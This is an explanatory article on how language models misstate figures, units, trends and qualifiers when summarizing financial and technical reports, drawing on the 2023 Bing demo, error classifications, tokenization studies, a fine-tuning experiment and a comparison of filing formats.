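# Errors in Figures, Units, Trends and Uncertainty When Language Models Summarize Reports

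## How a summary can distort a quantity

People often use language models to summarize company filings, scientific papers and engineering documents, whose value is largely in their numbers. A summary can misstate a quantity even when it copies every digit correctly. For example, it can leave out the note that figures are in thousands, or attach a correct figure to the wrong year.

An early public case came in February 2023, when Microsoft demonstrated its new Bing chatbot. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, opened the clothing retailer Gap's investor pages and asked the chatbot for the "key takeaways" from the company's third-quarter results. Mehdi called the result "a massive time savings", according to the South Western Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, compared the summary with Gap's results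 and found several wrong figures. The AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) reproduces Brereton's post, including Bing's sentences, so readers can check them against the original announcement by Gap Inc. (2022).

Gross margin is the share of sales left after subtracting the cost of the goods, and operating margin is the share left after also subtracting running costs. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. "Adjusted" figures leave out items the company treats as unusual. Here, they exclude $53 million of charges connected with the company's Yeezy Gap line and, for operating margin and earnings, an $83 million gain on the sale of a distribution center.

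| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Gross margin | 37.4%, adjusted | 37.4% reported, 38.7% adjusted |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 480 reported, 370 adjusted |
| Operating margin | 5.9%, adjusted | 4.6% reported, 3.9% adjusted |
| Earnings per share | $0.42, adjusted | $0.77 reported, $0.71 adjusted |
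| Sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | A possible fall in the mid-single digits in the fourth quarter |

The line on net sales is correct, and Bing copied it almost word for word. The 37.4% is a real figure, but Bing mislabeled it. The outlook gives the wrong direction and the wrong period. Bing's summary also includes full-year forecasts for operating margin (about 7%) and earnings per share ($1.60 to $1.75) that are not in Gap's announcement.

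Brereton called the 5.9% operating margin completely made up, and it appears nowhere in the announcement. But adding the $53 million of charges to Gap's reported operating income of $186 million gives $239 million, which is 5.9% of net sales. Gap's own adjustment also subtracts the $83 million gain, which lowers the margin to 3.9%. The match may be a coincidence, and $0.42 has no equally obvious origin, but a number missing from a document may still come from an incomplete calculation using its figures. Careful human checkers can mislabel figures too. Brereton's post gives 480 basis points as the adjusted fall in merchandise margin, but Gap's adjusted figure is 370.

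Microsoft replied that it expected mistakes during the preview period and wanted feedback (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*). The 2023 version of Bing is long out of date, so its performance doesn't show how often current models make errors. But researchers still classify and count the kinds of error it made.

### Copying and composing

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model uses the instruction and the document to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one, usually one of the more likely ones. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the computation, so each choice depends on the document and everything written so far. Writing a figure such as 412,500 usually takes several of these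 steps.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes two weaknesses in how models generate text that matter for figures. ("Hallucination" here means output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source.) A model can draw on the wrong part of the source and mix up facts about two similar things. For example, it might confuse figures from neighboring columns of a table. Also, because the model continues from its own earlier output, one mistake can lead to others, especially in longer texts. If it wrongly writes "revenue fell", it will most likely continue with text that fits a fall.

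Some sentences in a summary are near-copies of sentences in the source, and others are new. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) measured the proportions in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*. They took 1,000 annual reports of American companies, had five models summarize the section in which management discusses the year's results, and matched each summary sentence against the report. Two of the models mostly failed at the task. For the other three (Claude 2.0 and 2.1 from Anthropic and GPT-4 from OpenAI), 31% to 42% of the sentences were near-copies of one source sentence, another 9% to 15% fused two, and the rest were new.

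Copying is the safer of the two, but it can still distort a figure. One company in the sample projected "E&P capital and exploratory expenditures" (E&P stands for exploration and production) of about $2.9 billion for 2019. The matching summary sentence gave capital expenditures of $2.9 billion. By Cao and colleagues' measure, this is a near-copy, and the digits are right, but the summary applies the figure to capital spending in general instead of one branch of the business.

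The reports contained about 480 numbers each, while the Claude summaries contained about eleven and GPT-4's about six. A model has to choose which figures to include, and often has to round them, subtract them or calculate a rate of change. As a result, many figures in a summary don't appear in the source. Cao and colleagues found an average of 2.66 such numbers in each summary by Claude 2.0, and traced 86% of them to simple operations of this kind. In one case, the model had correctly rounded a figure from a table and changed its unit, following a note above the table. A number that doesn't appear in the source is therefore worth checking, but isn't necessarily wrong.

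### The parts of a quantity

A quantity is a number together with everything a reader needs in order to use it. It has a value, a unit, a scale, a subject, a period, a basis of comparison and some degree of uncertainty. Take an invented company whose annual report contains this table:

*In thousands of dollars, except percentages*

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 375,000 | 412,500 | 400,000 to 450,000 |
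| Operating margin | 15% | 12% | |

The cell for revenue in 2025 holds only the value, 412,500. The unit (dollars) and the scale (thousands) come from the line above the table, the subject from the row label and the period from the column label. The basis of comparison in this table is the previous year, but in other documents it may be a budget, a competitor or a group of untreated patients. Uncertainty is how far the true or eventual figure might differ from the one given. Accounts rarely include any for a past year's revenue, but the company gives a range $50 million wide for 2026. A reader who combines these parts learns that the company had revenue of $412.5 million in 2025, 10% more than in 2024.

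The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's *Form, order, and terminology* (2010) lets companies separate a figure from its scale. They may state amounts in multiples of dollars if a note saying so appears directly beneath the title of the statement, at the top of the money columns, or at a suitable point in the text. The wording was unchanged in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile, a website that carries the regulations. The rule also requires companies to mark negative amounts clearly, but doesn't prescribe how. Many use brackets, so a summary that omits them can report a loss as a profit.

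### What goes wrong

Suppose a summary of the invented report contains the sentence "Revenue was $412,500 in 2025." The digits match the table, but the figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand. This is a scale error, meaning a figure that is wrong by a power of ten. Anyone who knows the company will see that the figure is absurd, but a stranger may not, since many small businesses have revenue of that size.

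"Revenue was €412.5 million" is a unit error, a category that covers figures given in the wrong unit and figures converted incorrectly. This error is harder to notice than the scale error because a dollar and a euro are close enough in value for the sentence to look reasonable.

A misattributed figure is a real number from the source assigned to the wrong item, period or group, as in "Revenue was $375 million in 2025" when the true figure was $412.5 million. The error can also make correct figures misleading. The forecast for 2026 implies growth of 7% to 20% when compared with $375 million, but anything from a 3% fall to a 9% rise when compared with the true figure. Someone who checks the summary by searching the report for "375" would find the number and might be reassured.

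An invented figure is one that the source neither states nor implies, such as revenue of $437 million. "Revenue rose 10%" is not invented, because the 10% can be calculated from two numbers in the table. "Revenue rose 12%" would be a miscalculation. Readers cannot always tell a miscalculation from an invention, as with Bing's 5.9%.

Percentages of percentages deserve more space, because people get them wrong as readily as models do. The company's operating margin went from 15% to 12%. The difference between two percentages is a number of percentage points, so the margin fell by three percentage points. A percentage change is something else. The formula in Eurostat's *Percentage change* (2021) divides the later number by the earlier one, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 100:

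(12 ÷ 15 − 1) × 100 = −20

The margin fell from 15% to 12%, a drop of three percentage points, or 20%. Statistics Finland's *Per cent vs percentage point* gives the similar example of inflation falling from 3% to 2%, a decrease of one percentage point, or 33.3%. "Margin fell 3%" is false because it states the percentage-point change as a percentage. A reader who took it literally would calculate a margin of 14.55%. On revenue of $412.5 million, that would make operating profit about $60 million, up from $56.25 million in 2024. Profit actually fell 12%, to $49.5 million.

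A diagnosis rate that goes from 1% to 5% has risen by four percentage points, or 400%. The Journalist's Resource, which gives this example, warns reporters that people often confuse percentage points with percent, and advises them to check percentage changes even in government reports. A model may therefore be accurately copying a human writer's error from the source document.

A trend error is a wrong statement about the direction or strength of a change. "Operating margin improved to 12%" gives the right figure but the wrong direction if the margin fell to 12%. Errors of strength are harder to judge, because whether revenue that grew by 10% "surged" depends on the industry and the previous year, and two careful readers could disagree. Some trend statements contain no figures, so a reader can't check them by comparing digits with the source. For example, one summary in the study by Cao and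 colleagues accurately condensed a passage full of amounts into the remark that net income and net sales had increased while gross profit, as a share of sales, had decreased.

The summary "Revenue will reach $450 million in 2026" takes its figure, unit, scale, subject and period from the report, but it omits the lower end of the range and with it the possibility that revenue will shrink. Words or figures that limit a claim, such as a range, a condition, a comparison or "about", are called qualifiers. "Revenue of up to $450 million" would be literally true but almost as misleading. Gap's announcement used the qualifier "could" when it said that sales "could be down", and Bing's summary omitted both "could" and "down".

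### Published classifications

Ji and colleagues describe the broadest division in the research literature, between output that contradicts the source and output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. The division isn't specific to numbers. Revenue of €412.5 million is an example of the first kind, and Bing's forecast of a 7% operating margin is an example of the second. Brereton acknowledged that the forecast might have come from another document. Unverifiable output can be true, as Ji and colleagues point out, but few readers would want it in a summary.

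Cao and colleagues propose four types of numerical error. A fabricated number has no counterpart in the report. An arithmetic error is a wrong calculation from numbers in the report. For example, one company had unsecured term loans of $300 million and $250 million, and the summary gave the total as $600 million instead of $550 million. A rounding error is a discrepancy caused by rounding. A context mismatch is a number that means one thing in the report and another in the summary, such as a profit of $75 million that reappears as a debt of $75 million.

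Context mismatch was the most common type of error for all three models, although only about one in twenty figures was wrong in any way. It is also the most loosely defined type. In the published example, a summary sentence gives subscriptions as 89% of revenue in 2018. The report gave 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so the sentence is true but omits that the share had not changed. A stricter or more lenient reader might have classified it differently, and only the lead author checked the summaries, which covered 20 reports for each model.

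*Do LVLMs Understand Charts?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) classifies the errors in captions that models write for charts. A value error misstates a number from the chart, and a label error misstates text, such as a category or the wording on an axis. A trend error gets the overall direction of a change or comparison wrong, while a magnitude error gets its degree wrong. In the paper's example, a chart shows that American voter turnout declined between 1986 and 2014. A caption that describes turnout as "increasing" has a trend error, and one that describes it as "sharply decreasing" has a magnitude error. Another type covers information that the chart does not contain.

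By these definitions, the errors in the invented filing sort roughly as follows.

| Sentence in the summary | Error | Financial-report scheme | Chart scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $412,500 in 2025 | Scale error | Context mismatch | Value error |
| Revenue was €412.5 million in 2025 | Unit error | Context mismatch | Label error |
| Revenue was $375 million in 2025 | Misattributed figure | Context mismatch | Value error |
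| Revenue was $437 million in 2025 | Invented figure | Fabricated number | Value error |
| Revenue was about $420 million in 2025 | Wrong rounding (to the nearest ten million, it is 410) | Rounding error | Value error |
| Revenue rose 12% in 2025 | Failed calculation | Arithmetic error | Magnitude error |
| Operating margin fell 3% | Percentage in place of percentage points | Arithmetic error | Magnitude error |
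| Operating margin improved to 12% | Trend error | Context mismatch | Trend error |
| Revenue will reach $450 million in 2026 | Lost qualifier | No clear type | No clear type |

Several of these placements are debatable, which is one reason studies are hard to compare. The financial-report scheme groups four quite different failures under context mismatch, and because it counts individual numbers, it would miss a false trend stated without a figure. The chart scheme includes false trends but classifies both a wrong year and a thousandfold error as value errors. Neither scheme has an obvious category for the forecast that lost its lower end, although that error might matter most to someone deciding whether to invest.

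The more recent *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models with questions about company filings and sorted the failures more finely, into thirteen types, with separate ones for numerical precision, units and scales, mismatched periods, and faulty computation. Models were prone to mismatching periods and distorting trends when a question followed one company over several years. The test questions already named the company and topic, whereas a model writing a summary must also choose what to report.

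Researchers agree more about the names of these errors than about their causes. One explanation is that models handle numbers badly because they process 412,500 as a string of pieces and don't reliably represent its size or the arithmetic that connects it to 375,000. Another is that models tend to supply a figure where the source has none. The layout of reports may also contribute, since it puts "in thousands" in one place and the number in another. Or the figure may be correct but mislead the reader because the summary has dropped the range, condition or comparison that gave it meaning.

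## The view that models handle numbers badly, and the view that they lack restraint

An invented figure, such as the revenue of $437 million in the earlier example, can arise in two ways. The model may handle numbers badly and have misread a figure, lost track of its size or miscalculated. Or it may have written a figure because summaries of company reports usually contain one. In that case it lacked numerical restraint, the tendency to leave out a figure when the source does not supply one. A calculator might prevent a miscalculation, but it would not stop a model from writing a figure that has no basis.

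### How a number becomes tokens

The argument that models handle numbers badly starts with the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 and Ministral 3 split whole numbers into single digits, while Llama 3 and SmolLM3 can hold up to three digits in one token. The number 412500 therefore becomes six tokens in Qwen2.5 and perhaps two, 412 and 500, in Llama 3.

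A token is only an entry in a list, and nothing in it marks 7 as larger than 3. The model replaces each token with a row of numbers adjusted during training, and it has to learn from examples which digits are larger. It also has to infer a number's size from its length. For example, 412500 and 4125000 differ only in a final zero, but the leading 4 stands for four hundred thousand in the first and four million in the second. Since a model writes from left to right, it writes the 4 before the digits that determine its value.

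Standard training doesn't supply this information directly. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so it doesn't depend on how the model spread the rest of the probability. If the correct digit is 4 and the model gives it a probability of 0.6, the penalty is 0.51 whether the other 0.4 went to 5 or to 9. The penalty also doesn't depend on the digit's position. An error of one in the first digit of 412,500 changes the number by 100,000, but it can receive the same penalty as an error of one in the last digit, which changes the number by 1.

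Zuo and colleagues added a second penalty that depends on the distance between digits. It uses a similarity of exp(−*d*²/8) for two digits that differ by *d*, which gives 0.88 for 4 and 5 but 0.04 for 4 and 9. In the example above, the main part of this penalty is about eight times as large if the stray 0.4 goes to 9 instead of 5.

If models make numerical errors because training ignores magnitude, this change should help, and it did, but unevenly. One small model improved from 55.0% to 57.8% on school mathematics problems. Another, which read the time from pictures of clocks, improved from 82.4% to 97.6%. On questions about charts, however, no model gained more than 1.6 percentage points. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the harder part of that task is often finding the right value in the image. Summarizing a report is probably more like reading a chart than solving a math problem, since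 it mostly involves finding and copying figures.

A further test weakens the explanation. The researchers scrambled the distances so that the penalty no longer matched the real order of the digits. With only the main part of the penalty, one model's accuracy on the clocks still rose from 46.4% to 68.0%, compared with 68.6% when the distances were correct. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on telling the model which digits are close together.

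### Tests of number handling

Tokenization could plausibly cause numerical errors, but that doesn't show that it causes them in summaries. The study closest to summarization is an old one, White's *Probing of Quantitative Values in Abstractive Summarization Models* (2022). It examined eight models built specifically to write summaries, such as BART and Pegasus. These models have an encoder, which converts the source into rows of numbers, and a decoder, which writes the summary from them.

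White froze each encoder, gave it short artificial strings such as "10.3%" or "15.3 billion", and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to recover the value from the encoder's output. In other tasks, the probe had to produce a value in basis points, both ends of a range, the sum of two numbers, or the unit. If a probe cannot recover a value, the decoder may also struggle to do so. For comparison, White trained probes on random vectors and on BERT, a language model not trained to summarize.

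Most of the encoders beat the random vectors on most tasks, but not reliably. On percentages up to 99.9, four of the eight did worse than random, and no model was best throughout. The unit task told White little, because even random vectors let the probe pick the right one of 173 units 99.5% of the time. (Three of the summarization models nevertheless fell to between 43% and 73% on one version of it.)

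White suggested that poor encoding contributes to invented figures, but left that link for others to test. White's results are a reason to take the explanation seriously, but they come from models that date from around 2019 and 2020. The general-purpose models that people now use for summaries are much larger, and most have no separate encoder, so the results don't describe them.

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, tested five newer models that anyone can download: three versions of Qwen3.5, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. A model that represents quantities properly should give the same answer whether a problem mentions 3/4 of a liter or 0.75 liters. Atta-Duncan generated 3,600 word problems and rewrote their quantities as fractions, percentages, words, scientific notation or smaller units, for 8,600 prompts in all.

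The systems solved between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems in their original wording, and solved every version of the same problem in 84.8% to 98.1% of cases. Scores on problems in scientific notation were at first between 0.5% and 34.7%, because the grading program rejected answers such as "1.494 x 10^4". They rose to between 88.6% and 99.6% once Atta-Duncan allowed for this. The form of a number therefore still matters, but much less than the raw scores suggested, because some of the apparent errors were grading errors.

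Mistral Small 4 answered 98.0% of one set of problems correctly in the original units, but only 69.9% when the same quantities were given in smaller units and had to be converted. Of its 301 errors on the smaller-unit version, 265 differed from the right answer by an exact power of ten. One problem asked for the total length in meters of 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long. The model multiplied correctly to get 3,630 centimeters, but gave the answer as 3,630 meters instead of 36.3 meters.

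This kind of unit error could ruin a summary, since the digits are right but the figure is a hundred times too large. But it is weak evidence that models in general cannot represent magnitude, because the other four systems scored between 97.1% and 99.9% on the same conversions. Of Mistral's 265 errors, 253 came from two of the four problem types. The model got 98% right when it had to combine volumes, but 44% when it had to multiply a length. A model with a general inability to represent size would be unlikely to show such a large difference between problem types. Atta-Duncan ran this model with its reasoning mode off, and its typical reply to a conversion problem was only 11 tokens long, which leaves little room to write out a conversion. Perhaps it skipped a step that it could have carried out. Atta-Duncan did not vary the tokenizer, and draws no conclusion about whether tokenization caused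 the errors.

A similar error turns up in finance. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?*, asked models to calculate indicators from the full financial statements of Chinese companies and to give the results in a specified unit. Smaller models, with about 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), sometimes found the right values and then misplaced the decimal point. In the published case, the model had to answer in units of 10,000 yuan:

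| Indicator | Correct | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Working capital | −19,368.16 | −1,936.82 |
| Retained earnings | 75,991.92 | 7,599.19 |
| Total invested capital | 274,889.00 | 27,494.20 |

In plain yuan, a working-capital deficit of about 194 million became one of 19 million. The first two answers are correct except for the position of the decimal point. The third also has slightly different digits, so it contains another error. Tong and colleagues describe the problem as typical of weaker small models, but they give only this case and don't say how often it happens.

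Larger models made different kinds of mistakes. The paper describes five of them in detail, and none is an arithmetic error. In one, the model compared a single quarter's profit with a cumulative figure for the first nine months of the previous year. In another, it used all shareholders' equity where the formula called for the parent company's share. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated 79.6% of single indicators correctly when the prompt included the formula, but 64.9% when it did not. The arithmetic was the same in both conditions, but without the formula the model had to know which items to combine.

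Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, reached a similar conclusion about engineering. They asked models to design things such as controllers, circuits and load-bearing structures in 101 tasks, and checked most of the designs with simulations or other programs. The best model passed about 34% of the time. For three models from early 2025, the researchers labeled each failure by hand with one or more causes.

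Computation errors, in which the model chose the right method but got the arithmetic or algebra wrong, made up 9.0% of the labels for OpenAI's o4-mini, 7.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Missing engineering knowledge and violated constraints were each several times as common. Fabricated content made up 13.2% of the labels for Claude and 12.4% for Gemini, about twice the share of computation errors. That category includes invented equations and designs as well as invented parameters, so it doesn't measure invented figures alone. Still, the result is consistent with reports of unsupported estimates in systems engineering. Guo and colleagues conclude that numerical reasoning is not the main bottleneck. Summarizing a design document usually takes less calculation than producing the design, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the main bottleneck there either.

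### Li and Liu's experiment

The strongest evidence for a lack of restraint comes from an experiment that turned a model that almost never invented figures into one that nearly always did. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a model with 7 billion parameters, by continuing its training on a small specialized set of examples. One version learned from about 1,000 examples of financial prose, including summaries and lists of key points. Another also learned from 500 questions and answers about finance and 2,000 number exercises, such as calculating ratios and growth rates.

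Each version then summarized the same 240 short financial texts. Li and Liu had generated 160 of these and taken the other 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained no absolute figures (amounts of money or counts), although some contained percentages.

Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. An overt claim includes a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", and a simple pattern search finds it. A covert-explicit claim gives a bare quantity, such as "3.3 billion", which a checker must extract and compare with the source. A covert-implicit claim gives no amount, as in "maintained stable debt levels". The table gives the share of summaries with at least one flagged claim at each level.

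| Further training | Examples | Overt | Covert-explicit | Covert-implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Financial prose | 1,000 | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| More financial prose | 3,500 | 64.6% | 16.2% | 9.6% |
| Prose, questions and number exercises | 3,500 | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The paper's abstract gives 98%, but this must be a mistake, because the detailed results list 218 summaries out of 240, which is 90.8%. The paper gives the original model's figure as 5.4% in one place and 5.8% in another, while its count of 15 summaries would make it 6.3%. All three percentages are probably too high, because 14 of the 15 summaries were of real reports that contained figures. When Li and Liu inspected such cases, they found that the detector had flagged amounts that the model had copied correctly.

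The results for the other two levels are less reliable. Most of the 17.9% that makes the original model look worst on implicit claims comes from faithful paraphrases that triggered the detector. Two people checked a sample of the results by hand. Where they agreed, the detector had missed only 1 of 88 overt inventions, but 34 of 73 covert-explicit ones. The comparison between models therefore rests mainly on the overt column, where the jump from about 5% to more than 80% is far too large for detector errors to explain.

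The same invented figures also recurred across summaries, a pattern Li and Liu call template injection. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on 1,000 prose examples, and "USD 1033 million" in 28%. After the mixed training, "USD 1011 million" appeared in 50% of summaries and "USD 138 million" in 27%. The original model used none of these figures.

One source passage, from a report by the chipmaker Nvidia, gave a 142% rise in data center revenue but no amounts. The original model repeated the 142%. The prose-trained model wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1,038 million. The model with mixed training also gave revenue of USD 1.3 billion, but put growth at 11% and added that the data center business had grown 14% to USD 1.1 billion.

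These do not look like calculation errors. Nothing in the passage yields 1.3 billion, and a model that had misjudged the size of a number would not produce the same amount for unrelated companies. Li and Liu argue that the model had learned what a financial summary normally contains (revenue, growth, cash flow) and filled in each item whether or not the source included it.

Poor arithmetic seems to have had little to do with the invented figures. In a separate test of 50 financial calculations, the original model got none right, even allowing a deviation of 1%, yet it invented almost nothing when it wrote summaries. A version trained only on number exercises came within 1% on 16 of the 50. Li and Liu cite this improvement to rule out poor arithmetic as the main cause of invented figures, but it is weaker evidence, because 16 out of 50 is still too poor a score to show that the arithmetic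 was good enough.

### Did the number exercises make things worse?

Li and Liu also claim that training in arithmetic makes a model invent more figures. The evidence for this is much thinner, as the overt rates for the two halves of the test set show:

| Texts to summarize | Original model | Financial prose (1,000) | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 without absolute figures | 0.8% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
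| 120 with absolute figures | 11.7% | 69.2% | 91.7% |

On texts without absolute figures, the mixed training slightly reduced invention, from 116 summaries to 108. The overall increase came entirely from texts that did contain figures, where the count rose from 83 to 110. Li and Liu define "numerical discipline" by performance on texts without figures, so by their measure the model trained with number exercises was slightly more disciplined than the one trained on 1,000 examples of prose alone.

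Texts with figures are also poorly suited to testing for a lack of restraint, because the detector may count a miscalculation from the source's amounts as an invention. The same ambiguity arose with Bing's operating margin for Gap. Using a text without dollar amounts mostly removes it, because a model can't calculate a dollar sum from percentages alone.

The version trained on 3,500 examples of prose was meant to settle whether the content or the amount of training was responsible. It invented overt figures in 64.6% of summaries, against 90.8% for the mixed version with the same number of examples, and Li and Liu attribute the difference of 26.2 percentage points to content. But on artificial texts this control tended to repeat one kind of sentence until it reached the length limit, as it did in all 27 such cases that the researchers inspected. The repeated material mostly came from the source,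 so the model had less room to invent. Li and Liu acknowledge that this lowers the 64.6%, yet they maintain that the gap of 26.2 points is unaffected. The gap must be affected too, because it is calculated from that artificially low figure.

The mixed version also did not isolate the effect of the number exercises, because its training included the 500 questions and answers. The experiment gives good evidence that this training on financial prose made the model invent figures, but it is still unclear whether number exercises add to the problem.

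### From one small model to models in general

Li and Liu retrained one small model from 2023, adjusting only a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. This took a few hours on a single graphics card. They say larger models may keep more of their restraint under the same training. But larger models may instead invent figures that suit the company better and are harder to notice than the "USD 3.3 billion" that appeared in summary after summary.

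The stock figures may also come from the training examples, which Li and Liu generated artificially from public texts, but Li and Liu have not traced the figures to particular examples. If the example summaries often included amounts that were not in their sources, the retrained model was imitating bad examples. The result would still be a useful warning to companies that build their own financial models, but it would be weaker evidence of what fine-tuning does in general.

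Fine-tuning on financial material can also help. Tong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on 6,301 worked solutions from Gemini, and its accuracy on single indicators without formulas rose from 47.9% to 56.5%. Its scores on several other financial tests rose slightly. Tong and colleagues did not count invented figures in summaries, so their result doesn't contradict Li and Liu's, but it suggests that the choice of examples has a large effect. Li and Liu's prose-trained model also improved at listing key points, from 3.8 to 4.9 on a five-point quality scale, while its summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6, though each score covers only ten samples.

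The most important limit of Li and Liu's evidence is that the original model did not have the problem. Most people who ask for a summary use general-purpose models that haven't been retrained on financial prose, and Cao and colleagues found that such models seldom invent figures when given the filing. Li and Liu show that a model can lose its restraint and that restraint is not the same as good arithmetic. They don't show that a lack of restraint causes most errors in ordinary summaries.

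### Experiments that would separate the two views

Each view explains some errors better than the other does. Trouble with magnitude fits the misplaced decimal points and the 3,630-meter boards, while a lack of restraint fits the cash flow of USD 1,011 million. When a model invents a figure in a real summary, either explanation could be true, and the most direct way to find out would be to improve one ability while leaving the other unchanged.

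Li and Liu came close to doing this. They trained a version on number exercises only, but they report its calculations and not its summaries. Even its summaries would have revealed little, because the original model invented so few figures that better arithmetic could hardly have reduced them. It would be better to start with the prose-trained model, which invented amounts for 96.7% of the texts that had none. Researchers could give it a calculator, or train it on number exercises without the questions and answers, then confirm that its arithmetic had improved and test it on the same texts. The rate should fall a long way if bad number handling causes invention, but barely change if a lack of restraint does. The fall to 90.0% after mixed training looks more like the effect of a lack of restraint, but the added questions and answers make it hard to interpret.

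The reverse experiment would train restraint alone, by pairing texts that contain no amounts with good summaries that also contain none. Li and Liu propose this kind of training but have not tried it. Invented figures should then become rarer while the score on the 50 calculations stays the same. The test would also have to check that the model still reported figures when the source supplied them, since a model that never wrote a number would otherwise pass.

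A model may get better at handling numbers without learning when to leave them out. The distance penalty that Zuo and colleagues designed and number exercises can both teach a model which figure to write, but neither includes cases in which it should write none. The penalty applies only where the correct next token is a number. Where the correct next token is a word, the penalty is zero, even if the model is about to write "USD 3.3 billion". In number exercises, the right answer is always a number.

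Some existing tests already contain such cases. Tong and colleagues deliberately left a necessary report out of some questions, so the correct response was that the information was insufficient. For example, they asked for growth in a company's fourth-quarter cash flow but supplied only annual figures. Scoring these questions separately from the answerable ones would measure both restraint and calculation in the same model, on the same documents. It would still miss misattributed figures, which can occur even when a model calculates correctly and invents nothing.

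## The view that the layout of reports causes most errors

A figure in a report is easy to misattribute because it often appears some distance from the words that give its subject, period, unit and scale. On this view, most errors come from the layout of the source, and the remedy is to give models the same figures in a more structured form.

### From a table cell to a sentence

A person who looks at the invented company's table can see which row and column a figure belongs to, but a language model often doesn't receive the grid. A program first converts the report to text, and the table may reach the model as a single line:

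*In thousands of dollars, except percentages 2024 2025 2026 (forecast) Revenue 375,000 412,500 400,000 to 450,000 Operating margin 15% 12%*

To write "Revenue was $412.5 million in 2025", the model has to connect 412,500 to "Revenue", the nearest row label before it. It also has to match 412,500 to 2025 by working out that they are the second entry in the row and the second column heading. Then it has to apply the note at the start of this line, which gives the currency and the scale but exempts percentages.

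The model does not have to do this one step at a time, but its sentence is correct only if every join is correct, so small error rates add up. If a model got each of four joins right 98% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all four right about 92% of the time.

Blank cells make the columns harder to match. The operating margin for 2026 is missing, so its row has two numbers for three headings. If the 2024 margin were missing instead, the line of text would look the same, but the 15% would belong to 2025.

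Another difficulty is that the scale note may be many lines above the figure, beneath the title of the statement. Some systems split a long filing into passages and give the model only those that seem relevant to the question. If the passage with the revenue figure doesn't include the note, the model can't determine the scale.

XBRL removes several of these joins. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025) lists the parts of a tagged fact: a concept, a value, a unit, a reporting period and the company. The format's rules require amounts in whole dollars, as the accounting professor Ariel Markelevich explains in Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* (2026), so a reader doesn't need a scale note.

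| Part of the quantity | In the printed table | In XBRL |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 412,500 | 412500000 |
| Scale | Note above the table | Not needed |
| Unit | Note above the table | US dollars |
| Subject | Row label | Tag for revenue |
| Period | Column heading | Start and end dates |

Each fact in a raw XBRL file carries a code, such as "c-1", and the dates for that code are in another part of the file, so a model still has to match the two. *Open FinLLM Leaderboard* (2025) describes attempts to have GPT-4o calculate Coca-Cola's return on assets for 2023 from such a file. In one attempt, the model couldn't read the file. In another, it read the file but failed to find the code for that year's net income. An ordinary program can look up these codes reliably, so it makes sense to run one first and give the model the facts with their dates attached.

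### The same filings in three formats

Markelevich, Marcelo Farr, William Johnson and Alexis Montecinos tested how much the format matters. They drew a random sample of 5,000 American annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and asked a language model to extract 26 accounting measures, such as total assets and current income tax expense, rather than summarize the reports. The model received the financial data as plain text, HTML (the format of web pages, which marks the rows and cells of a table) or XBRL.

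| Error rate | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Measures from the main statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Measures from the notes | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

The first row comes from Lugo, and the others come from an earlier post by Markelevich (2025) for XBRL US, an organization that promotes the format. The two accounts probably describe the same sample, because if about a tenth of the answers came from the notes, the rates for the two parts of the reports average 18.2%, 16.1% and 9.3%, close to Lugo's totals.

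In that case, scale errors explain most of the advantage of XBRL. The overall error rate was 6.56 percentage points lower with XBRL than with HTML, and scale errors account for 5.70 of those points, or 87%. For plain text, they account for 89% of the difference. Subtracting the scale errors leaves the three formats almost level:

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors other than scale errors | 10.08% | 9.94% | 9.08% |

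The calculation is only approximate. Markelevich writes that about half of all errors were scale errors, but the published rates work out to 45% for plain text and 37% for HTML. The results still support a narrower claim about layout. Models often miss the scale note, and scale errors almost disappear when models don't need it. XBRL also labels each figure with its subject and period, but this seems to have done little to reduce the remaining errors.

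According to Lugo, these included taking the wrong figure and confusing one line of the accounts with another. Invented figures made up less than 2% of answers when the model had the filing, so a tendency to invent figures can't explain most of the remainder either. Some of the remainder may not be model errors. The team used commercial databases, which often regroup a company's figures under standard headings. If the correct answers came from these databases, a model that copied the company's own figure could have been marked wrong.

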